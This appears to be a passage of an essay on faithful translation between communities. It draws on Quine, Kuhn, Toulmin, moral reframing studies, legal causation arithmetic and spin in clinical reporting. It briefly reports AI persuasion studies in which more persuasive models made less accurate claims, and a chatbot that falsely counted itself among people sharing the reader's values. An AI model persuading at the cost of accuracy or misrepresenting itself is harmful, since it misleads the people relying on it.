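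Quine argued that a linguist studying an unknown language could write several translation manuals that all fit everything its speakers say or would say but disagree with one another, and that no further fact would make one of them right. If people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, for example, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Kuhn argues in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that most of Quine's arguments could equally support the opposite conclusion, that there is often no correct manual at all. Kuhn's problem matters more to an assistant, because when every available rendering of a medical paper loses something, the assistant has to decide what to lose. When two renderings fit everything physicians would ever say about the paper, a judge can safely use either.

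In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn also described rival groups of scientists as language communities whose communication has broken down, and suggested that they become translators. Robinson reads the passage as an account of "interepistemic translation", meaning translation between communities with different ways of knowing, and divides it into nine stages. The scientists first look for words that cause trouble between the groups but not within either one. They then describe the disputed cases in everyday words that both groups share, and each group tries to predict what the other would say. Kuhn warns them not to attribute the other side's odd remarks to error or madness.

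An assistant could use the same procedure on "bias" by describing a study with honest researchers and forgetful nurses, then predicting whether each reader would call the study biased. An epidemiologist probably would, but a lawyer might not, so the assistant should replace the word or explain it.

Robinson doubts that rival groups are as eager to learn from each other as Kuhn suggests. Translation researchers who track readers' eye movements and people who read Derrida tend not to read each other's literature. An assistant can save both groups most of the effort of learning from each other, although people who see only the finished translation may never learn the other group's vocabulary.

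Davidson objected in 1974 that people do translate such texts. Kuhn, for example, explained Aristotle's physics in modern English, and his readers understood him. Galison adds a historical objection in *Trading with the Enemy*. He found that experimental physicists did not see their practices as incommensurable before and after special relativity arrived in 1905.

Kuhn argues in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982) that interpreting an old theory in a later language is different from translating it. A modern reader can learn what Aristotle meant by "motion", just as an English speaker can learn Japanese, but someone who knows two languages can't always replace each sentence in one with an equivalent sentence in the other. This seems right, though the claim is more modest than the word "incommensurable" suggests. An assistant with enough space can explain almost any concept,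 but it may not find a single word to replace it without changing what the original sentence claims, so a user who wants a one-line version will have to accept some loss of meaning.

Choosing what to lose in translation is partly a matter of judgement. Kuhn compares it to translating literature, where responsible translators can disagree. He also insists that incommensurable theories can still be compared, so an assistant should still say which theory predicted an eclipse correctly, even when translating between them is difficult.

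### Trading zones

People can often work together without fully understanding each other's concepts. In *Trading Zone*, Galison borrows this idea from anthropologists who studied trade between very different cultures. The traders may develop a simple shared language, called a pidgin, which can grow into a creole rich enough for poetry. Galison uses "trading zone" for the places where scientific groups coordinate despite their limited understanding of each other's concepts.

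In one of Peter Galison's examples, two people trade a salt shaker for a statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to one of them and an ornament to the other, but they only have to agree on the exchange. Galison finds something similar in a rule for synchronising clocks. One person sends a signal at noon, and the receiver sets a clock to noon plus half the signal's round-trip time. French military geographers used the rule in their daily work. Henri Poincaré used it in physics, where it defined what it means for two distant events to be simultaneous, and in his philosophical writing about time.

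The nurses' union and the hospital could do the same with a form for recording near misses. The form might have fields for the date, the time, whether the nurse had napped and whether the car left its lane. The union might treat the completed forms as proof that nurses are overworked, while the hospital might want them for its insurer. An assistant could help them draft the form without settling what the forms are for.

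A shared language of this kind helps people act together but does little to explain what things mean to them. Galison says the traders strip away meaning and memory when they pass an object into the zone. Someone who wants to know why the statuette is sacred needs that meaning and memory, and a secular reader of a sermon needs the same kind of background.

### Translations that do not undo each other

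Two people may translate each other correctly and still argue about different things. *Translations Should Invert*, a LessWrong post, describes this happening to two imaginary mathematicians, Alice and Bob.

Alice uses classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Bob uses intuitionistic logic, in which a person needs a proof to assert a statement, and needs a proof of A or a proof of B to assert "A or B". He therefore won't assert "A or not A" about an unsolved problem. He also treats "not not A" as weaker than "A". Suppose Alice can prove that her lost keys are somewhere in the house. She would say that they are in one of the rooms. Until he knew how to find the right room, Bob would say only that the keys can't be absent from every room.

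Bob can make sense of Alice's statements with the double-negation translation, devised by the logician Kurt Gödel, which adds "not not" at various points in a sentence. Anything that Alice can prove by classical logic then becomes something that Bob can prove by his own. For example, he reads her "A or not A" as "not not (A or not A)", and proves it like this:

1. Suppose that "A or not A" is false.
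2. Then A can't be true, because that would make "A or not A" true. So we have "not A".
3. But "not A" also makes "A or not A" true, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So "A or not A" can't be false.

Bob has not shown which of the two holds, and the translated sentence doesn't require him to. Alice takes Bob's statements to be about what is provable, so she adds "provably" in various places.

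Both translations work, but neither reverses the other. Suppose Alice argues for C, the axiom of choice, which says that it is possible to choose one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. Bob takes her to mean "not not C" and argues against that. Alice translates his argument in turn and takes it to be about something like "it is provable that nobody can prove C to be unprovable". She replies that this isn't quite what she meant, but that she can answer it anyway. Bob then adds more double negations when he translates her answer. Both can always reply, but each thinks the other keeps changing the subject.

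The author once had a real argument of this kind about decision theory. The author described an agent who picks an action, and the other person reinterpreted this as an agent who picks a probability for each action and then lets chance decide. The author replied by treating the choice of a probability as an action, but the other person could then imagine an agent who randomises over probabilities. Neither thought the difference was especially important, but it kept them from addressing each other's arguments.

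Several commenters objected to the mathematical example. One argued that any argument against "not not C" is also an argument against C, so the topic doesn't really drift. The author replied that Alice would notice this only if she read Bob's "not" as an ordinary "not", which would already fix the problem. Another commenter pointed out that in the basic kind of constructive mathematics, all of Bob's reasoning is also valid in classical logic, and Alice can cancel the double negations. The author agreed that this would avoid the problem, but expected it to return if Bob began arguing about the logic itself. The commenter also noted that some constructive mathematicians add axioms that contradict classical logic, in which case Alice could not simply accept Bob's conclusions.

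These objections weaken the story of Alice and Bob, but they don't apply to the argument about decision theory. That example is only one person's account of one dispute, so it shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

Another commenter suggested using plain English. The author answered that people use English words differently too. One person may use "probability" to mean a degree of belief and another to mean a long-run frequency, so they still have to translate.

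A more promising suggestion was to label whatever the translation adds, so that the other side can remove it later. The commenter doubted that this would work for people who think in very different terms, but an assistant that carries messages both ways can at least keep the original wording. Suppose that a researcher reports an association between naps and near-misses, and the assistant tells the forecasting forum that there is "some evidence that naps help". The forum objects that the evidence is too weak to justify advising nurses to nap. If the assistant translates only this objection, the researcher will hear that people reject her advice, when she gave none. With her original sentence in hand, the assistant can tell the forum what she actually claimed before passing anything on. (Translating a text back can also serve as a test of a single rendering.)

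### Conditions that a word carries with it

A word may also imply a condition that its usual readers assume without thinking. *Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether language models state such conditions when they restate mathematics for a neighbouring specialty.

Claude Opus 5 was asked to restate the sentence "Every vector space admits a basis" in the language of module theory. A vector space is a collection of things that can be added together and multiplied by numbers from a "field", a number system that allows division by anything except zero. A module is similar, but its numbers may come from a system without such division, such as the whole numbers. A basis is a set of building blocks from which every element can be made in exactly one way. The model wrote that every module admits a basis, which is false. For example, take a module over the whole numbers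 with only two elements, 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Then 3 × 1 is the same element as 1 × 1, so the element 1 can be made in more than one way. The model needed to add "over a field", which the original sentence left out because "vector space" already implies it.

Seven models rewrote 45 statements from three pairs of specialties. When they moved a statement to the more general specialty, they widened its scope in 60.6% of rewrites and never narrowed it. In the other direction, they narrowed it in 28.3% and widened it once. Claude Opus 5 widened scope least often, in 46.7% of its rewrites, and Claude Sonnet 5 most often, in 73.3%. The differences among the models could be due to chance.

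Wang and colleagues also searched for words such as "field" to see whether the models had stated the missing condition. Claude Opus 5 stated it in 8 of the 37 rewrites that needed it. On statements written by mathematicians, three models together stated it in 3 of 72. These counts are probably too low, because in a check the search found only about half of the conditions that an expert reader found.

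Most of the wider statements were still true. In an earlier run with two of the models, about 95% or more of the rewrites in the general direction were true, even though the models had widened many of them. A reader who only wants a correct theorem may lose nothing, but the rewrite is unfaithful if it credits an author with a general theorem when the author stated only a special case. The situation test can't detect this because it doesn't work for theorems.

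Telling Claude Opus 5 to state every necessary condition raised the count from 8 to 33 out of 37. It also made the model state redundant conditions more often and more than tripled the length of the rewrites. Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction isn't the remedy, because the model still doesn't track when a condition is needed. For most users, though, the instruction looks worthwhile, because a missing "over a field" can make a statement false, while a redundant one only takes a moment to read.

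The same thing could easily happen outside mathematics. In a journal of paediatrics, "patients" usually means children, and the authors may not say so. An assistant restating a finding from the journal for a newspaper should write "children", because the newspaper's readers won't assume the patients are children. The study tested only mathematics, so it doesn't show how often models get this wrong in medicine.

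### What the assistant can do

When a word has no exact counterpart, the assistant can explain it, borrow it, use the closest word and say what it leaves out, or admit that the claim doesn't translate.

A short explanation, or gloss, is enough for most false friends. Glosses work well when a text has one or two difficult terms, but ten of them would make a paragraph unreadable.

Borrowing is better when the reader will meet the term again, look it up or have to answer someone who uses it. A judge who will hear two statisticians argue should learn "rate ratio". A historian reading a series of opinions on hadith should learn *isnad*, the chain of people who passed a report on, because varying English translations could look like different ideas. Kuhn warns that borrowed terms have to stay separate from the vocabulary they join. Italics and a definition at first use help, as does using the word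 only in that sense.

An approximate word suits readers who need the claim only once and whose decisions don't depend on what the word leaves out. A journalist could describe a "weak" hadith as "poorly attested" and add that many scholars still allow preachers to cite it. Without that note, readers might think a preacher who cited one was being dishonest.

The assistant should say that a claim doesn't translate when any substitute would answer a question that the source never addressed. This should be rare, and the assistant can still explain what the source does say. Suppose that a forecaster asks what probability a "sound" hadith has of being authentic. Nobody can check such grades against a record of what Muhammad actually said. The assistant might answer:

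> Scholars graded this report sound, meaning they found an unbroken chain of reliable transmitters and no hidden defect. The grade isn't a probability, so I can't convert it into one.

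## Reasons that one community accepts and another does not

An atheist can understand every word of a sermon and still find no reason in it to do what the preacher asks. Defining the terms won't help her, because she rejects the rule, shared by the preacher and his congregation, that a command in scripture is a reason to act.

### Grounds and warrants

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described such rules in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject. She supports the claim with the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda, which is her grounds. If someone asks what a birthplace has to do with nationality, she needs a warrant, a rule that lets the grounds support the claim. Her warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If someone doubts that rule, she can give its backing, here the law on nationality.

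Toulmin held that backing varies by field. The table lists five invented arguments for letting nurses rest and pairs each with a reader who might accept its grounds but not its warrant.

| Reason | Grounds | Warrant | Backing | Possible doubter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | The Bible commands a weekly day of rest | People should do what scripture commands | Scripture is the word of God | An atheist |
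| Precedent | An appeal court held a hospital liable for a similar crash | Courts should treat like cases alike | The rules that bind lower courts | A sleep scientist |
| Personal testimony | A nurse says a nap kept her awake at the wheel | People can usually tell what helped them | Everyday experience | A statistician |
| Randomised trial | Nurses picked by lot to nap did better in a driving simulator | If a lottery decided who napped, the nap probably made the difference | Probability theory | A nurse who has never driven home in a simulator |
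| Formal model | A model of sleep predicts two hours of better alertness | Real people behave roughly as the model predicts | The model's past predictions | A judge who wants evidence about one driver |

The sleep scientist may well think that the appeal court decided correctly. The ruling still tells her nothing about sleep.

Probability can make the same point about testimony. The odds of a hypothesis H after hearing evidence E are

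odds(H | E) = odds(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose two readers both give a 20% chance that naps help, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then read a nurse's story about naps, and both understand it correctly. One thinks the nurse is four times as likely to tell her story if naps work as if they don't, so his odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. The other, a statistician, thinks people praise useless remedies as often as useful ones, so she multiplies her odds by 1 and stays at 20%.

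Two readers who disagree about that multiplier can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, without either being irrational. Freeborn (2026) argues in *Change My View* that persuasion in such cases requires people to converge on the background assumptions they use to weigh evidence. He supports this with a formal model and 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a view and invite others to change it.

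Authors seldom state a warrant that their readers share, so an assistant that restates only the claim and the grounds leaves outsiders to guess why the grounds support the claim. The assistant should usually state the warrant too and attribute it to the author.

### Reporting, adding and replacing

Suppose a preacher writes, "The hospital must not roster nurses for seven days running, because God commanded a day of rest," and a user wants this restated for the hospital's board. The assistant could report the reason and explain that the preacher believes the commandment binds employers, and that in his church a commandment outweighs convenience. The board may not be persuaded, but it will understand what the congregation wants and how firmly.

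The assistant could also add a reason: "The preacher doesn't mention it, but tired nurses may make more mistakes." Or it could replace the preacher's reason and write only that nurses should have a day off because tired nurses make mistakes.

The replacement argument and the preacher's are open to different objections, so it's hard to see how one could be a faithful translation of the other. If a study found that nurses made no extra mistakes on the seventh day, the replacement would fail but the preacher's argument would be unaffected. A theologian who showed that the commandment makes an exception for care of the sick would damage only the preacher's argument. There is still some case for calling the replacement a translation, because it supports the roster change the preacher wants, he may well believe that tired nurses make mistakes, and the board can act on it.

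Replacing the commandment with fatigue creates a new argument, and a replacement like this sometimes changes the conclusion too. Fatigue justifies a day off on any day of the week, and perhaps none for a nurse who works short shifts. The commandment, as the preacher reads it, requires one particular day for everybody. A board that offered Wednesdays off would fully satisfy the fatigue argument and might be puzzled that the congregation was still unhappy.

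The Bible itself offers a partial way out. Exodus bases the day of rest on God's rest after the creation, whereas Deuteronomy adds that servants should rest as their masters do. If the preacher relied on Deuteronomy, the assistant can report a reason that a secular board may already accept, and it is the preacher's own. If he relied only on Exodus, quoting Deuteronomy would be adding a reason. (An assistant that mentions only the most congenial of an author's reasons can still mislead by selective emphasis.)

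The assistant can still write a new argument and offer it as "a different argument for a day off". A user who wants the roster changed may need that more than a translation.

### Moral reframing

Psychologists have tested whether people are persuaded by moral reframing, which means replacing the reasons for a conclusion with ones based on moral values the audience already holds. Much of this research uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Surveys have found that American liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on the other three.

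Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published six experiments on reframing in 2015. They first asked 93 liberals to write arguments that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered persuasive writers a chance at a $50 bonus. Only 9% appealed to more conservative values, while 74% appealed to liberal ones and 34% contradicted conservative values. Similarly, when 84 conservatives wrote to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, only 8% appealed to liberal values.

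In the other four experiments, people read a short article and rated their agreement with a policy on a five-point scale. The table shows how much more the target readers supported the policy after the reframed article than after the comparison article.

| Policy | Reframed reason | Comparison | Target readers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Purity: uninsured people spread disease | Fairness: health care is a right | Conservatives | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
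| Military spending | Fairness: the military helps poor people advance | Loyalty and authority | Liberals | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness: equal treatment | Conservatives | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| Official English | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | A history of neckties | Liberals | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

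These effects are moderate, with wide intervals, and come from samples of 258 to 306 people. The "conservatives" are also less conservative than the word suggests, because the participants leaned liberal and the figures for conservatives are estimates for a person one standard deviation to the right of the average. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant moderate, that is 4.7 in the health care experiment and 4.9 in the marriage experiment. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* describes the findings as mixed, and as inconclusive on whether conservatives also respond to the values that liberals favour.

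The reframed articles were new arguments. Unlike a right to health care, fear of infection gives no reason to treat a broken hip. The military article seems to have worked partly by convincing liberals that the armed forces reduce inequality, a factual claim that isn't part of the usual argument for military spending.

Later results are mixed. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* tested videos that appealed to national loyalty and personal liberty. According to *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024), the videos weakened conservatives' anti-mask beliefs for at least a week. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla judge the literature positive overall but list several studies that found little or no effect. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports success with messages about the 2016 presidential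 candidates, but in its second study the predicted interaction between message and ideology was not significant on two of three measures and only marginal on the third.

Environmental messages have held up worst. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, a preregistered replication from 2023, tested appeals to loyalty, authority and purity separately and concluded that such language may not be enough. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated a 2016 experiment, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. In both of its studies, appeals to conservative values failed to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) was much larger,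 testing the ten most-cited kinds of climate message on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well in both parties, which counts against the theory that messages need tailoring to a party.

One explanation is that researchers have been guessing people's values from their politics. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people, in which most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Matching a climate message to a person's actual top value helped modestly, but assuming the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An assistant makes the same guess if it responds to "rewrite this for conservatives" by appealing to patriotism and purity.

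### Reframing by language models

Language models can now reframe arguments for individual readers. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a short chat with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no chat. All participants first filled in a questionnaire on the five moral foundations, and the researchers instructed the model to argue from the values each person rated highest. In one sample conversation with a person who cares about authority, the model cites leading medical organisations' support for transgender health care.

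Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations immediately after the chat. A week later, in the researchers' most heavily adjusted analysis, the gain in people's willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, had fallen from 0.23 to 0.04 on their index. The gain in agreement with statements about rights hardly fell, from 0.088 to 0.087, but so many people had dropped out by then that the second figure is statistically compatible with no effect.

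Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of matched values from the effect of six polite exchanges with a persuasive chatbot, because the control group had no conversation. They found larger gains where the chatbot's arguments fitted a person's values more closely, but they didn't randomise the fit.

A far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did randomise the strategy. It had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, across three experiments with 76,977 participants. Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinion by 8.34 percentage points, and a prompt to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. The moral reframing prompt did significantly worse than the basic one. This doesn't show that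 well-matched reasons fail, because models may be bad at reframing on instruction or may misjudge what a stranger values. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also found no overall advantage when GPT-4 used the language and beliefs of an American political party.

So an assistant has little excuse for replacing an author's reasons on the ground that nothing else would reach the audience. The success of the information prompt doesn't justify adding as many facts as possible either, because in the 19-model study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

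### Religious reasons in public

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether citizens should replace their reasons when they speak to people who don't share them. Jürgen Habermas lets citizens use religious language freely in public debate, but he thinks only reasons in generally accessible language should count in parliaments, courts and government offices. He asks secular citizens to help translate religious reasons, since believers would otherwise carry the whole burden. One of his examples is the belief that God made human beings in his own image, which he says philosophers turned into the idea that all people have equal dignity.

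By the standard used here, that is mostly replacement. The biblical claim explains human dignity by pointing to a creator, and the secular version keeps the dignity but drops the explanation. Habermas acknowledges that such translations lose something, as he wrote happened when sin became guilt. Nicholas Wolterstorff raises a stronger objection, that many believers think their religion requires them to base political decisions on their faith. An assistant that gives such a person's argument a secular basis therefore removes a part they consider essential.

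The political philosopher John Rawls described a way to argue from other people's premises without pretending to hold them. In "reasoning from conjecture", a speaker starts from what she takes to be her listeners' basic beliefs and tries to show that those beliefs give them reason to accept a political principle. For example, a secular lawyer might argue to a church that its own teaching about conscience supports religious freedom for Muslims.

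Many people feel uneasy about offering reasons they don't believe. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose a message that would win conservatives over to environmental action. Most (73%) chose the message in conservative terms, mainly because they thought it would work, and those who refused it wanted to stay true to their own values. Participants on the whole felt more authentic about the liberal message, whichever one they chose. The more recent *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) reports that liberals are less likely to share a cause they support if the post uses conservative values. Conservatives shared messages regardless of the framing.

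The philosophical version of this unease is that giving people a reason you don't accept treats their convictions as levers. Rawls's answer was disclosure: the speaker must be sincere, and must say openly that she does not assert the premises she argues from. This seems to me a good answer

 as far as sincerity goes, because it changes what the speaker asserts. "Scripture requires rest, so change the roster" asserts a premise about scripture. "If you accept that scripture requires rest, you have a reason to change the roster" asserts only a conditional, which an atheist can sincerely believe.

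The chatbot in the transgender rights experiment fell short of this. In one message, it wrote "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", which counts a language model among the people who hold the reader's values. It could have written "If compassion and fairness matter to you" without weakening the argument.

The atheist's conditional may still be false after she discloses her unbelief, because she may have misread the scripture or chosen a verse that most of the tradition reads differently. An assistant also has to consider the author whose argument it is translating. If it gives the preacher's conclusion a new reason, it needs to tell the reader that the preacher didn't offer that reason. Saying so may make the text less persuasive, which matters to a campaigner but not to someone who asked for a translation.

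### Deep disagreement

Sometimes two communities share no premise to argue from. Philosophers call a disagreement deep when people differ about both the answer to a question and the standards for settling it. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, trace the idea to Robert Fogelin, who in 1985 described clashes between "framework propositions", the basic commitments that people use to assess everything else. *Belief beyond reason* lists two typical signs: the disagreement spreads to the reasons each side offers, and it persists after both have offered them. In Toulmin's terms, each side answers a challenge to its warrant with backing that the other side also rejects.

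*Bridging the Divide* (Willis, 2026) suggests that language models could help with deep disagreements, which it distinguishes from "socially fraught" ones, where people could make progress but fear the consequences of speaking. In socially fraught disagreements, people can rehearse arguments with a model without losing friends. In deep ones, Willis suggests, a model could point out that the two sides are using different frameworks, and could carry information between them when each has a rational incentive to misinform the other. For example, a union might play down a study favourable to the hospital because it expects the hospital to make too much of it.

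A go-between of this kind is useful only if it is accurate, and the changes in certainty that Belem and colleagues measured would be especially harmful where neither side can check the other's evidence. The published reply, *Bridging Divides and Building Resilience*, raises other doubts: people may not want to practise with a model, the practice may not carry over to real arguments, and someone who has rehearsed well may still fear for her job.

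Agreement may not be the right aim for a tool here. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed a prototype, CONSIDER, that argues against the user to help her understand her own values better. They point out that a person who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after a chat may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferential. *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* offers more hope of rational agreement, based on the purposes that people's concepts serve. The preacher and the hospital board may never agree on why nurses should rest, but both need a roster, so they can compare proposals by how well they meet that need.

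An assistant can help without resolving the dispute. It can tell the board that the preacher would not regard evidence about errors as relevant, and tell the preacher that the board would not regard a commandment as binding. Each can then stop offering the kind of reason that the other does not accept.

### The nurse's crash in court

Courts and epidemiologists have more in common than preachers and atheists do, but they ask different questions. Suppose a nurse skips her nap, crashes on the way home and sues the hospital, and the court asks whether skipping the nap more likely than not caused the crash.

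"More probably than not" is the usual standard of proof in a civil case, and people commonly read it as a probability above 50%. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some civil claims, such as fraud, and proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" for a criminal conviction. Courts rarely attach numbers to those two standards, though judges surveyed tend to put them near 75% and 90%.

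The study reported that nappers had 0.80 times the rate of near-misses of the other nurses. The court wants the comparison the other way round, because the nurse skipped her nap. Inverting the ratio gives 1 / 0.80 = 1.25, so nurses who skipped the nap had 1.25 times the nappers' rate. The attributable fraction is the share of their near-misses that would not have happened if they had napped:

(1.25 − 1) / 1.25 = 0.20, or 20%

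In the counts used earlier, the nurses who didn't nap reported 233 near-misses and an equally large group of nappers reported 187. If the nap explains the difference, it would have prevented 46 of the 233, so the chance that it would have prevented one picked at random is about 20%. At the far end of the study's interval, the ratio is 0.66, which inverts to about 1.52, and the chance is 34%. At the near end, the chance is 3%.

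Skipping the nap would have to more than double the rate for the figure to exceed 50%. Some American courts have applied this as a test. In 1995, a federal appeals court reconsidering *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects, required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Other courts treat doubling as a guide, because a claimant may have further evidence about her own case.

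The 20% depends on several assumptions, and the lawyer needs to see them:

- The association has to be causal. If the nappers' drives were 10% shorter and near-misses rise in proportion to distance, the ratio per mile is 0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89, and the fraction drops to 11%. If their drives were 20% shorter, nothing is left for the nap to explain.
- Near-misses have to stand in for crashes. Naps might prevent a larger share of crashes than of near-misses, perhaps because a sleeping driver doesn't brake. They might also prevent a smaller share.
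- Naps must never cause near-misses. If some nurses wake up groggy, the 46 is a net figure. Naps might prevent 70 of the 233 and cause 24 new ones, which would make the true fraction 30%.
- Both groups have to report their near-misses equally well.
- This nurse has to resemble the average nurse in the study who skipped a nap.

Her lawyer will probably attack the last assumption, and she may be right to. A starting probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If a dashboard camera shows the car drifting off the road with no braking, and an expert testifies that this is six times as likely in a crash that a nap would have prevented as in any other crash, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. The study isn't enough to win the case alone, but it could help win it alongside other evidence.

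Even a group figure of 60% might not satisfy a court without evidence about the individual. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (Massachusetts, 1945), a bus had forced a woman's car off its course, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The court accepted that the odds somewhat favoured her claim against the company but held that this was not enough. The forecaster would bet on those odds. Both communities have the same evidence and do the same arithmetic, but they disagree about whether a frequency alone justifies a conclusion about a particular event.

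"The study proves that skipping the nap caused the crash" is therefore unfaithful. It turns an association into a cause, near-misses into a crash and a group into one woman, and even if all of that is granted, the figure is only 20%. "The study is irrelevant" is also unfaithful. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A finding can do that without reaching 50%, though a judge may still exclude it. Because 20% isn't zero, the hospital's lawyer would also go too far by writing that the study shows the missed nap did not cause the crash.

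The assistant could give the lawyer this:

> In a two-year study of 412 night-shift nurses, those who napped before driving home reported near-misses at 0.80 times the rate of those who did not (95% interval 0.66 to 0.97). The study lists shorter commutes as a possible reason for the difference. By my own calculation, which is not in the study, a nap would have prevented about 20% of crashes among nurses who skipped it, if napping caused the whole difference and affects crashes as it affects near-misses. The interval gives a range of 3% to 34%. This is below the civil standard of more than 50%, but it describes a group, so evidence about this nurse's drive could raise or lower the figure in this case.

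The first paragraph is the translation, and the second adds a reason that points the lawyer towards evidence she lacks, such as a study that counted crashes or a record of how long her client had been awake.

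## Spin against a view and improvement of it

An assistant can keep an author's reasons and still make them look weak. Suppose the editor of the union newsletter suspects that the hospital will offer naps instead of shorter shifts, and would like the nap study to look unconvincing. She could print this:

> Nurses who napped before driving home still reported near-misses. The data are consistent with a difference as small as 3%, and shorter commutes might explain it.

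The study supports both sentences, but most readers will conclude that the nappers did hardly any better than their colleagues, when they reported about a fifth fewer near-misses. This is spin, which means selection, emphasis or wording that leaves a misleading impression even if each sentence is true.

### How true sentences mislead

An editor who checks whether the source supports each sentence of a rendering would catch "naps made no difference" but miss the problem with the newsletter item, because readers draw the false conclusion themselves. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how they do this in lectures he gave in 1967. In one of his examples, which *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) discusses, B remarks that a friend who works in a bank hasn't been to prison yet. B implies that the friend is the sort of person who might end up there, without saying so. This implied claim is called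 an implicature.

Grice thought that listeners work out implicatures by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. *Grice's System*, a course handout, lists his maxims for cooperative speakers, including "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Be orderly". When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for a way to interpret it as cooperative. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) includes a test question in which someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The expected interpretation is that the performance was dull, since Betsy would have mentioned anything better. Similarly, if 3% is the only figure in the newsletter item, readers assume that the editor had no more informative one.

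The situation test makes the gap in the check easier to see. As before, S and R are the situations that the source and the rendering allow. Let I be the situations that fit what readers gather between the lines. The sentence-by-sentence check confirms that S ⊆ R. But an audience with context set C ends up with C ∩ R ∩ I, so to avoid misleading anyone the item has to satisfy

S ⊆ R ∩ I

The editor's item fails because S includes situations in which the true reduction is 20% or 25%, and readers who took the hint have ruled those out. They have also ruled out the likelier values, since the data are about seven times as probable if the true reduction is 20% as if it is 3%, by the approximation behind the study's interval. The set I is hard to check because it varies with the audience. For example, a statistician who reads "as small as 3%" will ask for the other end of the interval.

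Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. Betsy could have added "and it was wonderful", and the editor could add "though the best estimate is a fifth". An assistant that has to leave something out can often prevent a false impression by adding a short phrase like these.

The table alters the faithful newsletter item in four ways.

| Change | Altered line | What readers may gather |
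|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The data fit a difference as small as 3%." | The difference was probably tiny |
| Order | "Shorter commutes might be the reason that nurses who napped before driving home reported about a fifth fewer near-misses." | The commutes are the main finding |
| Loaded synonym | "Nurses who napped before driving home admitted to about a fifth fewer near-misses." | The nappers had more near-misses and hid them |
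| Emphasis | "Nurses who napped before driving home still reported near-misses." | Napping failed |

The loaded synonym is the easiest to catch. Using "admitted" comes close to claiming that the nurses had something to hide, so a strict checker would reject it. A change in order is harder to catch, because the altered line leaves nothing out and every text has to start somewhere. A sensible default is to keep the author's order unless the receiving community has its own convention, as newspapers do.

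All four techniques can also flatter a finding. "Up to a third fewer near-misses" is as misleading as "as small as 3%".

### Spin in clinical trials

Medical researchers have measured spin for years, mostly spin that flatters a treatment. A clinical trial normally has a primary outcome, the result its designers chose in advance as the main test. When the primary outcome shows no statistically significant difference, the report may emphasize something that went better, such as the results for one subgroup of patients. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) examined 72 such trials from December 2006 and found spin in the conclusions of 42 of the abstracts (58%) and in 13 of the titles. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 trials and found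 spin somewhere in the abstract in 57% of them.

Boutron and colleagues count a report as spun by its writers "whatever their motive", so researchers can apply the definition to language models without establishing what a model intended. But the definition covers only spin in a treatment's favour, so a report that buried a real benefit would not count. The percentages also depend on judgement, because, as *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out, it isn't always easy to tell spin from a balanced and thorough account.

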